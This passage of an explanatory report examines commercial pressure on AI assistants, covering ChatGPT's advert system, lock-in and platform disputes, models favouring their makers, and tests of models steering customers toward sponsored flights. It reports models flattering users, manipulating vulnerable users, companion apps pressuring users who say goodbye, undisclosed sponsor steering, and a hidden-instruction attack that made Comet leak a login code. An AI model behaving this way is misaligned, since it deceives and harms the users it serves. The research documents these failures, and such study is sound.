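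Adverts were still a small part of this, at about 2% of the autumn total. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

Sales had started from nothing in February, so OpenAI had probably collected less than $300 million by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion, it would have needed about $550 million a month for the rest of the year, more than six times the August rate. The 2030 goal is twice the company's total revenue in late 2026. That is about $83 a year for each of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT weekly in October, compared with roughly $1 a year at the August rate. At six cents a view, each person would have to see nearly four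 adverts a day, though a larger audience or higher prices would reduce that number.

OpenAI can pursue these targets for a long time without changing the assistant's answers. It can show adverts in more countries, beside more subjects and in more parts of the screen, or sell more persuasive formats, and in 2026 it did some of each. It also loses less money when some users leave than when others do. In August, losing a free user cost OpenAI about $1 a year in advertising revenue, while losing a Go subscriber also cost it $96 in fees. By that measure λ, the cost to OpenAI of each dollar of harm to a user, is much lower for people on the free plan, although this leaves out the fees from those who would have subscribed later.

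### How ChatGPT selects an advert

OpenAI sets out its current rules in a help page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Suppose someone on the free plan asks for recipes for a dinner party. In outline, the system works like this:

1. It excludes users who should not see adverts, including anyone OpenAI believes is under 18, and conversations on subjects it treats as sensitive.
2. It uses a custom language model to infer what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. If personalisation is on, it can also draw on past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier clicks on adverts.
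3. It compares this with each advert's text, the web page behind it, and hints from the advertiser about suitable conversations.
4. It ranks the eligible adverts by a combination of factors that includes relevance and the advertisers' bids.
5. It shows the winner in a labelled box below the answer. By default, the model that writes the answers does not receive the advert.

Qiu and Mei describe the ranking as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

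price = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance / winner's relevance.

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. A furniture shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays $2.00 / 0.8, or $2.50, a click. Weighting bids by relevance makes it expensive to show people irrelevant adverts. But relevance doesn't measure value for money. A meal kit is as relevant to a dinner party as the ingredients bought separately, even if it costs twice as much.

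How money affects the ranking of adverts has become clearer since the launch. In February OpenAI said that if several adverts suited a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first, and did not mention bids. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or use bidding that aims for a result such as a purchase. To track these results, advertisers can install a *pixel*, code on their own websites that reports what visitors do there, so that OpenAI can learn which adverts lead to sales.

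Advertisers see totals, such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. They can now choose more precisely who sees their adverts. In February OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and by August it was offering *custom audiences*, a term that in online advertising usually means a list of people the advertiser supplies. OpenAI can offer these and still keep its promise if it requires the lists to be long enough.

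### What answer independence covers

OpenAI's policy of answer independence rules out deals like Practice Fusion's with Purdue, in which a sponsor paid to change the advice. A hotel chain, for example, can't buy a mention in an answer, a higher place in a list or a more favourable description. The limited outside evidence is consistent with this policy. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a count by a marketing firm, found that in 96% of cases the advertiser was not among the answer's cited sources. This is only a rough check, because an answer can favour a company without citing its website, and a large company may earn a citation on merit.

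The policy is less informative about training. If someone asks how to keep a flat cool in summer, ChatGPT might recommend closing the shutters by day and opening the windows at night. It might instead compare portable air conditioners, which would give a manufacturer a relevant place to advertise. No advertiser would have influenced either answer. But if OpenAI trained later models to favour answers that led to more advertising revenue, ChatGPT would recommend shutters less often.

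OpenAI would have a motive to do this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, cites a large study of ChatGPT use in which users asked for product or service recommendations in only about 2% of conversations in 2025. Adverts would be worth more if people discussed shopping more often. But OpenAI's January principles promise that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which, taken literally, rules out rewarding revenue. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't check this without access to the training data and methods.

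An experiment could test part of the promise. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it).

A researcher could ask about the hot flat a thousand times from an account with adverts and a thousand times from one without. If the answers on the account with adverts recommended air conditioners more often, something connected with the adverts might be affecting them. But if both accounts used the same model, a bias from training would appear equally in both, and this test would miss it. To detect it, the researcher would need to compare the model with a version trained without the commercial goal, which only OpenAI could provide.

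An advert can also influence the user without changing the answer. Someone who has just read sensible, impartial advice may be more inclined to trust the advert below it, although OpenAI notes that an advert is not an endorsement. If the user shares the advert with ChatGPT to ask about it, ChatGPT can draw on that conversation in later chats when the chat-history setting is on. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence over the replies.

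Sponsored Agents go further by making the advert itself a conversation. Users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses before moving to the company's website, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. This protects the original answer but doesn't make the agent impartial, and a user can go from advice to a sales pitch without leaving ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues' experiments with e-book readers suggest that such an agent can be very effective at selling.

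### Adverts near health questions

In January OpenAI said that adverts in the test would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help page now rules out adverts near "personal health, mental health, or politics". OpenAI also says there that some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria, though not near personal health conversations.

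The word "personal" could make a large difference. Someone who asks about a lump in their neck is clearly discussing their own health, but someone who asks what dental implants cost, or which magnesium supplement is best, may not be. OpenAI hasn't broken one of its five principles, because the original rule applied to the test and the company had said it would expand as its safeguards matured. But people who remember the January announcement may believe that ChatGPT shows no adverts near any discussion of health.

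The marketing firm SE Ranking found adverts on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. It also found some adverts on prompts about news and politics, more than half of them unrelated to the question. These figures justify an investigation but don't prove that OpenAI broke its rules, because the firm's "healthcare" category may include insurance and clinic prices, and its "politics" category also covers other news. A better count would require people to read each conversation and judge whether it concerned someone's own health.

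OpenAI's software has to make the same judgement, and NYU Stern questions whether it can do so reliably across billions of questions. If people who see adverts asked 100 million personal health questions a week and the software recognised 99% of them, adverts could still appear with the other million.

European regulators may soon have better information. On 31 August, the day OpenAI announced that its advertising revenue had reached $1 billion a year, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The designation requires OpenAI, among other things, to assess serious risks to consumers and keep a public archive of its adverts.

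### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first academic audit of these adverts, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, about one for every 35 conversations.

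The adverts were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. They generally promoted a company rather than a particular product, and about 57% came from the retail and information sectors. This is good evidence of what appeared on the screen, but it can't establish whether ChatGPT would have given the same answers without adverts.

Accounts representing poorer people saw more adverts, whatever their race. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an advert were multiplied by 0.98. If that pattern holds across the whole range, an account with an income of $50,000 would have nearly three times the odds of one with $100,000 (0.98^50 is about 0.36). Rounding in the 0.98 alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about two to three and a half.

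Lurie and colleagues could not determine the cause. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, since ChatGPT's system can use a person's general location, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The researchers found no significant effect of race but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. Outside the experiment, the difference between rich and poor is probably larger, because people who can afford the more expensive plans see no adverts.

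### What other companies do

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' public policies in May 2026:

| Assistant | Where adverts appear | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the free and Go plans | Adverts do not influence answers |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some countries, inside the AI summary | Google's existing auctions choose the adverts |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the advert relates to the conversation |
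| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Meta may use chats to personalise adverts on its other services |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings | Sellers can't pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers |

Google places adverts closest to the AI's own words, inside its summaries. These adverts can still have labels, but readers come to them partway through the text, whereas ChatGPT users reach the advert after the answer. Google has been more cautious with its Gemini app. In January it said it had no current plans for adverts there (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By spring it had not ruled them out, according to Search Engine Land.

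Copilot's "ad voice" is unusual because it gives the user a reason to look at the advert. It could usefully explain why an advert for walking boots has appeared, or it could be a sales pitch that resembles the advice above it. Microsoft uses the whole conversation within a session to trigger adverts, so a user who mentioned a walking holiday ten questions earlier might see the advert for boots.

Anthropic has made the strongest promise. According to Qiu and Mei, it said that Claude would stay free of adverts, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no unsolicited product placements from other companies. Quartz reports that Anthropic also uses the promise to sell Claude. Breaking it would therefore lose the company some of the goodwill it has advertised for. But Anthropic made the promise before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its public shareholders can now compare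 its results each quarter with those of rivals that sell adverts.

The promise bans only "unsolicited" placements of other companies' products, so it doesn't cover products a user has asked about or Anthropic's own. An assistant without adverts can also help advertisers elsewhere by sharing user data. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* cites research finding that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity shared some user data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. That data did not necessarily include what people wrote in their conversations.

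### Adverts in the tools that assistants use

Adverts can also reach an assistant's users through outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI model call an outside tool, such as a shop's product search, and read the results. The business that runs the tool can include paid listings in those results. A Claude user who connects a shopping tool might receive links that earn the tool's operator a commission, even though Anthropic has sold no adverts.

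In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how often tool servers carry adverts. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 tool server addresses and found 101,363 servers that anyone could use without logging in. They tested many of the tools with questions written by a language model, and looked for sponsored labels and affiliate codes in the results and the tools' descriptions. They found evidence of adverts on 579 of the open servers (0.57%), and actual adverts in the results from 226.

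So advertising is rare in these tools, at least in the public ones. Pouryousef and colleagues regard their count as a minimum, because another 159,724 addresses required a login. The number of servers is also a poor guide to how many people see the adverts, since one popular shopping tool may get more use than thousands of abandoned ones.

The adverts that did appear were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 adverts had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for choosing the advert. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Most of the tools' adverts were affiliate links. A tool that earns commission may return the same results it would have chosen without it, but neither the assistant nor its user can easily check whether it does.

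The tools also showed different adverts when a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something. Repeating a question produced almost identical sets of adverts, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the subject but changing the purpose, for example by asking to buy the product online, reduced the overlap by 0.40. The amount of disclosure stayed the same, even when the user was closer to buying.

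The businesses running the tools placed 54.4% of the adverts themselves, while outside services and content accounted for 4.0%. Pouryousef and colleagues couldn't attribute the remaining 41.7%. The businesses therefore placed about 93% of the adverts with a known source, though this share may be too high because their adverts are the easiest to trace. The researchers also identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and chat apps, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions.

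A labelling agreement among the networks would therefore miss most of these adverts. Ordinary ad-blocking lists would miss them too. EasyList, the best-known one, matched only 4.5% of the links. The researchers propose adding a standard field to MCP in which a tool declares each paid item, its advertiser and its destination. The user's app could then display the label without relying on the model to repeat it. Operators would still have to fill in the field honestly, and they have a reason not to, because agents in laboratory tests were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored".

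## Lock-in, self-preference and engagement in AI assistants

An assistant's maker can profit at its users' expense without selling adverts, because it also gains when people find the assistant hard to leave, buy the maker's other products, or spend longer chatting. Managers sometimes pursue these gains knowingly, for example by banning a competitor. Harm to users can also be an unintended side effect of training a model on whatever they seem to like.

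### Memory and the cost of leaving

After a year, an assistant may have information about a child's nut allergy, its user's preferred tone for work emails and a half-finished tax return. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that agents may also request passwords, financial records and health information, and that they work better the more data they can access. A rival starts with none of this, so it may seem worse for the first few weeks even if it is the better product.

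An AI assistant's memory is useful, and many people would object if a company removed it, whereas HP's cartridge check gave printer owners nothing in return. The lock-in that memory creates is mostly a side effect, but the maker decides how easily users can move their saved memories to another assistant.

Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $5 a month more to someone, but setting it up would take an afternoon they value at $60. They would need a year to recover the cost of switching. If importing their saved memories cut that cost to $10, they would need two months. Making it easier to switch therefore raises λ, the current maker's cost of harming its users.

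ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their past conversations. A folder of old chats isn't much use by itself, so in March 2026 Anthropic introduced a quicker way to switch. The user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it remembers, and then pastes the reply into Claude. Google introduced a similar method for Gemini that month and also let people upload their chat archives. Competition for ChatGPT's users gave both companies a reason to make switching easier. But the method relies on the old assistant to produce a complete list, and users can't easily check what it left out.

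European data protection law gives people a right to transfer the data they have given one company to another. Under regulators' guidance, this right does not cover what a company has inferred about them, which could include an assistant's memory such as "prefers cheap hotels, but not for work trips".

Connected accounts are harder to move than saved memories, because the user has to give the new assistant permission to use each email account, calendar and shop. Habits can't be exported at all. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Many missed the way GPT-4o talked to them, even though they still had their memories and accounts.

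### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Switching is easier when a rival is available in an app that people already use. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia the same way they might message an airline. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also offers its own assistant there, Meta AI.

On 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. Existing services had until 15 January to leave. The ban covered ChatGPT but not customer-service bots such as a travel company's. Meta said the interface was meant for customer support and that general-purpose chatbots sent too many messages and needed a different kind of support, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*.

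Meta could have limited the number of messages from any business, including a busy travel company, but it chose a rule that removed Meta AI's competitors regardless of their traffic. This was a deliberate commercial decision, even if the real burden of heavy traffic on its systems was part of the reason.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025), which had earlier fined HP over its cartridges, was already investigating the prominence of Meta AI in WhatsApp. In December 2025 it imposed *interim measures*, temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. On 4 March 2026 Meta offered to let rivals back into WhatsApp for a fee.

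In Brazil, where the competition authority, CADE, had also intervened, the fee was $0.0625 for each ordinary message, according to AI News' *After Europe, WhatsApp will let rival AI companies offer chatbots in Brazil* (2026). At that price, a month's $8 subscription to ChatGPT Go would cover 128 replies, or about four a day, with nothing left for computing. Meta argued that the fee was commercially reasonable and that the Brazilian order forbade only exclusion. CADE disagreed in April and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied.

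In June, the European Commission took the same view of the fee, describing it as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It gave Meta five working days to restore free access. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

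Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that other European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Its argument has become stronger since 1 October, when it resumed charging all businesses for ordinary replies to customers (Meta, *WhatsApp Business Platform*). Free access now gives AI companies an advantage over a hotel or a shop. A fee based on Meta's costs would be easier to defend than a ban or a price that few rivals can afford.

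The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's technical arguments and its claim that rivals didn't need WhatsApp. People can open ChatGPT in its own app, but the ban probably hurts newer assistants more, since few people will install an app they have never heard of.

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026). On 4 December Meta gave Twin, a small French assistant, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies on WhatsApp everywhere except the EEA, Türkiye and Brazil. *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026) reports that competition authorities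 in all three places had ordered Meta to admit rivals. These authorities acted much faster than regulators did in the Google Shopping case, but their orders did not change Meta's policy anywhere else.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon tried to keep out an assistant that its customers had chosen. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy one. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and declined to use an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

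Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from shopping on Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

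On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The case then returned to the lower court. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open whether an agent's maker could be liable under other laws.

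Amazon's security argument has some merit. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet open a user's email and pass on a login code. An assistant with access to a shopping account could be tricked in a similar way into buying something. If assistants had to identify themselves, Amazon could investigate such problems more easily, but it could also block every assistant except its own.

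Amazon also had commercial reasons to object to Comet. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that it must filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers. An assistant that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle is also unlikely to click on a sponsored one. Amazon made about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it would have had reason to object even if the browser were perfectly secure.

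In April 2025, Amazon also introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that can buy a product from another company's site while the customer stays in Amazon's app. Amazon learns what its customers buy elsewhere and keeps them from getting used to the other shop.

### Alexa for Shopping

In May 2026 Amazon combined Buy for Me and other tools into Alexa for Shopping, an assistant that recommends products using a customer's shopping history and preferences. It can also show a year of past prices, watch for deals and fill a basket, according to Amazon Ads, the company's advertising business. The price history can help shoppers see when a "sale" price is the usual one.

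Amazon Ads also tells sellers that they can "be part of the conversation" through sponsored products and prompts. Amazon had tried this earlier with Alexa+, its general voice assistant. Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) explains that from August 2025, people who asked for product recommendations on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, could receive a mix of paid and unpaid suggestions.

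Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon doesn't tell users how Alexa for Shopping weighs Amazon's own products against others, or how much profit margins and advertising affect its choices.

The limited outside evidence doesn't suggest that adverts dominate Amazon's AI recommendations. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports on 12,810 recommendations that a company selling AI marketing services collected in May and June. Of these, 14.3% were for products with a sponsored listing on the matching search page, and 83% of those also ranked there without payment. So about 2.4% of the recommendations were for products that appeared there only as adverts.

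But 40.9% of the recommended products did not appear on the visible search page. Alexa may have found better products that the ordinary ranking had missed, or products that earn Amazon more. Without data on Amazon's margins, the study can't show which explanation is right. The search page is also hard to treat as a neutral standard, since researchers have found signs that it favours Amazon's own brands.

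### Whether models favour their makers

In October 2026 Dan Saltman of the privacy software company Redact found hidden text on WhatsApp's help pages, written for an AI to read. One note told the AI not to recommend a data protection regulator to people who couldn't delete their accounts. Another covered users who had mentioned a lawyer, and told the AI not to cite the law that gives Europeans the right to complain. Saltman points out in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026) that WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users about this right.

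In *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, Rijo (2026) reports 102 such notes on 80 of the 545 pages. WhatsApp said they were instructions for its customer-support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them. The bug explains why outsiders could read the notes but not why WhatsApp wrote them. A company may have good reason to stop a support bot from giving legal advice, but withholding a regulator's name from someone who can't delete their account goes further, because it protects the company and leaves the user worse off. The notes alone don't show how often the bot followed them.

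There is much less evidence that general-purpose assistants promote their makers' products. Kran and colleagues (2025) tested for this with *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts designed to reveal six kinds of manipulative behaviour in language models. They gave the prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and had three other language models judge the replies. One of the six kinds was brand bias, which they tested with questions such as which chatbot is best. Some models favoured their own makers. But people who ask ChatGPT whether ChatGPT is good may expect some bias, and the test didn't include ordinary shopping questions.

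Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, investigated the cause of self-preference. In about 20,000 queries, they gave four widely used models tasks such as matching positive and negative words with the names of AI companies. The models strongly favoured their own names, makers and chief executives. The preference vanished when the researchers used the developers' direct interface, where the models often seemed unable to identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that a competitor had made it, it favoured the competitor.

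This suggests that a company can create the bias just by telling a model its name, probably without meaning to. The model may have learned from ordinary text that people speak well of themselves and their employers. Auditors often test models through the direct interface because it is cheap and easy to automate, so they could find no bias in a model that favours its maker in the app most people use.

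The researchers saw similar preferences when models evaluated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. It is unclear how often this costs users money. A good test would be to ask an assistant to recommend a product, such as a cloud storage service for a family, and compare its answers with independent ratings of Google's service and its competitors. The existing studies are too narrow to show whether assistants commonly steer people towards their makers' products.

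### Training on users' approval

Assistants learn partly from *reward signals*, scores that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. Companies can base these scores on experts' judgements, automatic checks or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User approval is useful because people often know when an answer has helped them. But they also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model can score well by flattering them.

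A simple example shows how a change in the weights can produce this. Suppose training adds a quality score to an approval score multiplied by a weight *w*:

| Answer to "Is my business plan good?" | Quality | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a serious flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.5 |

Training favours the honest answer as long as *w* is below 0.5. Above that, it favours praise, even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone.

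OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model began praising almost anything. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

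OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. That November, the *New York Times* reported that people who tried the new version were also more likely to come back each day. The flattery was a side effect of training, but OpenAI deliberately chose to trust favourable numbers over the testers' doubts when it released the update. Those numbers measured how much people liked the model rather than how well it advised them.

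An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might easily miss the manipulation.

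People also like flattery that harms them in small ways. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, a flattering model made people more certain they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

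Anthropic has found a similar problem in real conversations with Claude. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations for ones in which the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe distortions of belief were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300. But users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than usual. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for this would teach its model to have more of these conversations.

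### Assistants that keep people talking

Some companies train directly for longer conversations. Chai, a companion app in which people chat with AI characters, openly made engagement its goal and described its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Its software generated several possible replies, predicted which would keep the user talking, and sent that one. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

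In the DarkBench tests, Kran and colleagues also looked for replies that encouraged users to treat the model as a friend, which could keep them coming back. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations. Across all models and categories, the judges found manipulative behaviour in 48% of conversations. The prompts were designed to provoke it, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. Companies have since replaced all of these models. A friendly reply may also be what a lonely user wants.

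Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp tested a moment when the user's wishes are clearer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they used a language model to play a user who chatted with a companion app and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times with each of six apps and counted replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user there:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
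|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some characters made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or described grabbing the user's arm. Others said they had just taken a selfie and asked if the user wanted to see it. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did any of this, so a companion doesn't need such tactics to work. The replies alone can't show whether the other companies wanted their characters to use these tactics. A model could have picked them up from romantic fiction, but a company that tracks how long people stay has little reason to remove them.

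Of the five apps that used manipulative replies when users said goodbye, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had trained for longer conversations. Entertaining replies can also keep people talking, and most of the extra time may come before anyone tries to leave. The rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes is therefore a poor measure of how strongly an app is designed for engagement.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative goodbye as after a neutral one. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that counted only messages would have treated the angry replies as a success.

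The same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reaction, while teasing the user with something interesting provoked a weaker one. A company that tracked both how much users wrote and how many cancelled might therefore drop the needy and coercive messages but keep teasers such as the offer of a selfie.

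## Tests of whether models side with a sponsor

A booking site earns more when customers buy a particular ticket, and it can use one line of the system prompt to ask its AI assistant to favour that ticket. Several research teams have tested what models do when asked to favour a ticket that is a bad deal for the customer.

### The flight-booking test

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and contained a request to favour them, worded in one of three ways. The wording made no significant difference to the results. The model had to suggest one of two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the other, a difference of about $750 on average.

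The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's general preference for one airline, such as Emirates, could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned before answering).

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average across customers and reasoning settings, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

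Claude's 28% average combines two very different results. With extended thinking, it almost never recommended the sponsored flight, so it must have recommended it in more than half of the trials without extended thinking. A booking site that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore make the same model much more likely to side with the sponsor.

When the researchers wanted a direct answer, they told the model to add nothing else, so it could not suggest the sponsored flight and then mention the cheaper one. A real customer would usually get a longer reply and might see both prices.

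### Richer and poorer customers

The system described some customers as neurosurgeons, law-firm attorneys or technology executives, and others as warehouse workers, hospital aides or single parents. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, recommending it to 65% of the richer customers and 8% of the poorer ones. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it to both groups at almost the same rate.

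The groups also differed in why they were travelling. The richer customers were going to concerts, holidays and professional retreats, while the poorer ones had urgent problems with a landlord, a job or a relative. A model might have given price more weight for the poorer customers because their trips were emergencies. Either way, the neurosurgeon got no benefit from paying about $750 more, since the flights were otherwise similar.

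In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the company would earn. They then fitted an equation to the models' choices. If *p* is the probability of recommending the sponsored flight, its *log-odds* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the equation was:

log-odds = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare.

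Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. A large β means the model steers less when the extra cost is a bigger share of the customer's savings. An extra $750 is 15% of the savings of a customer with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000. A large γ means the model steers more when the company earns more.

Most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. By contrast, the human adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's economic model steers customers more as the extra commission grows. An AI model doesn't receive the commission, so its behaviour depends mainly on whether the company asks it to steer. A smaller commission would give the company less reason to ask, but an assistant whose system prompt hadn't been updated would probably keep steering.

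The models sometimes recommended the sponsored flight to customers who could not afford it, which made little sense even as salesmanship. They did so 21.4% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper flight. When customers could afford neither flight, the rate was 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to 93.3% of the poorer customers.

### Sponsors mentioned without disclosure

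In another test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked the assistant to book it. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and whether it then disclosed the sponsorship. The ranges below cover richer and poorer customers and the available reasoning settings:

| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably, if mentioned | Did not disclose the sponsorship, if mentioned |
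|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

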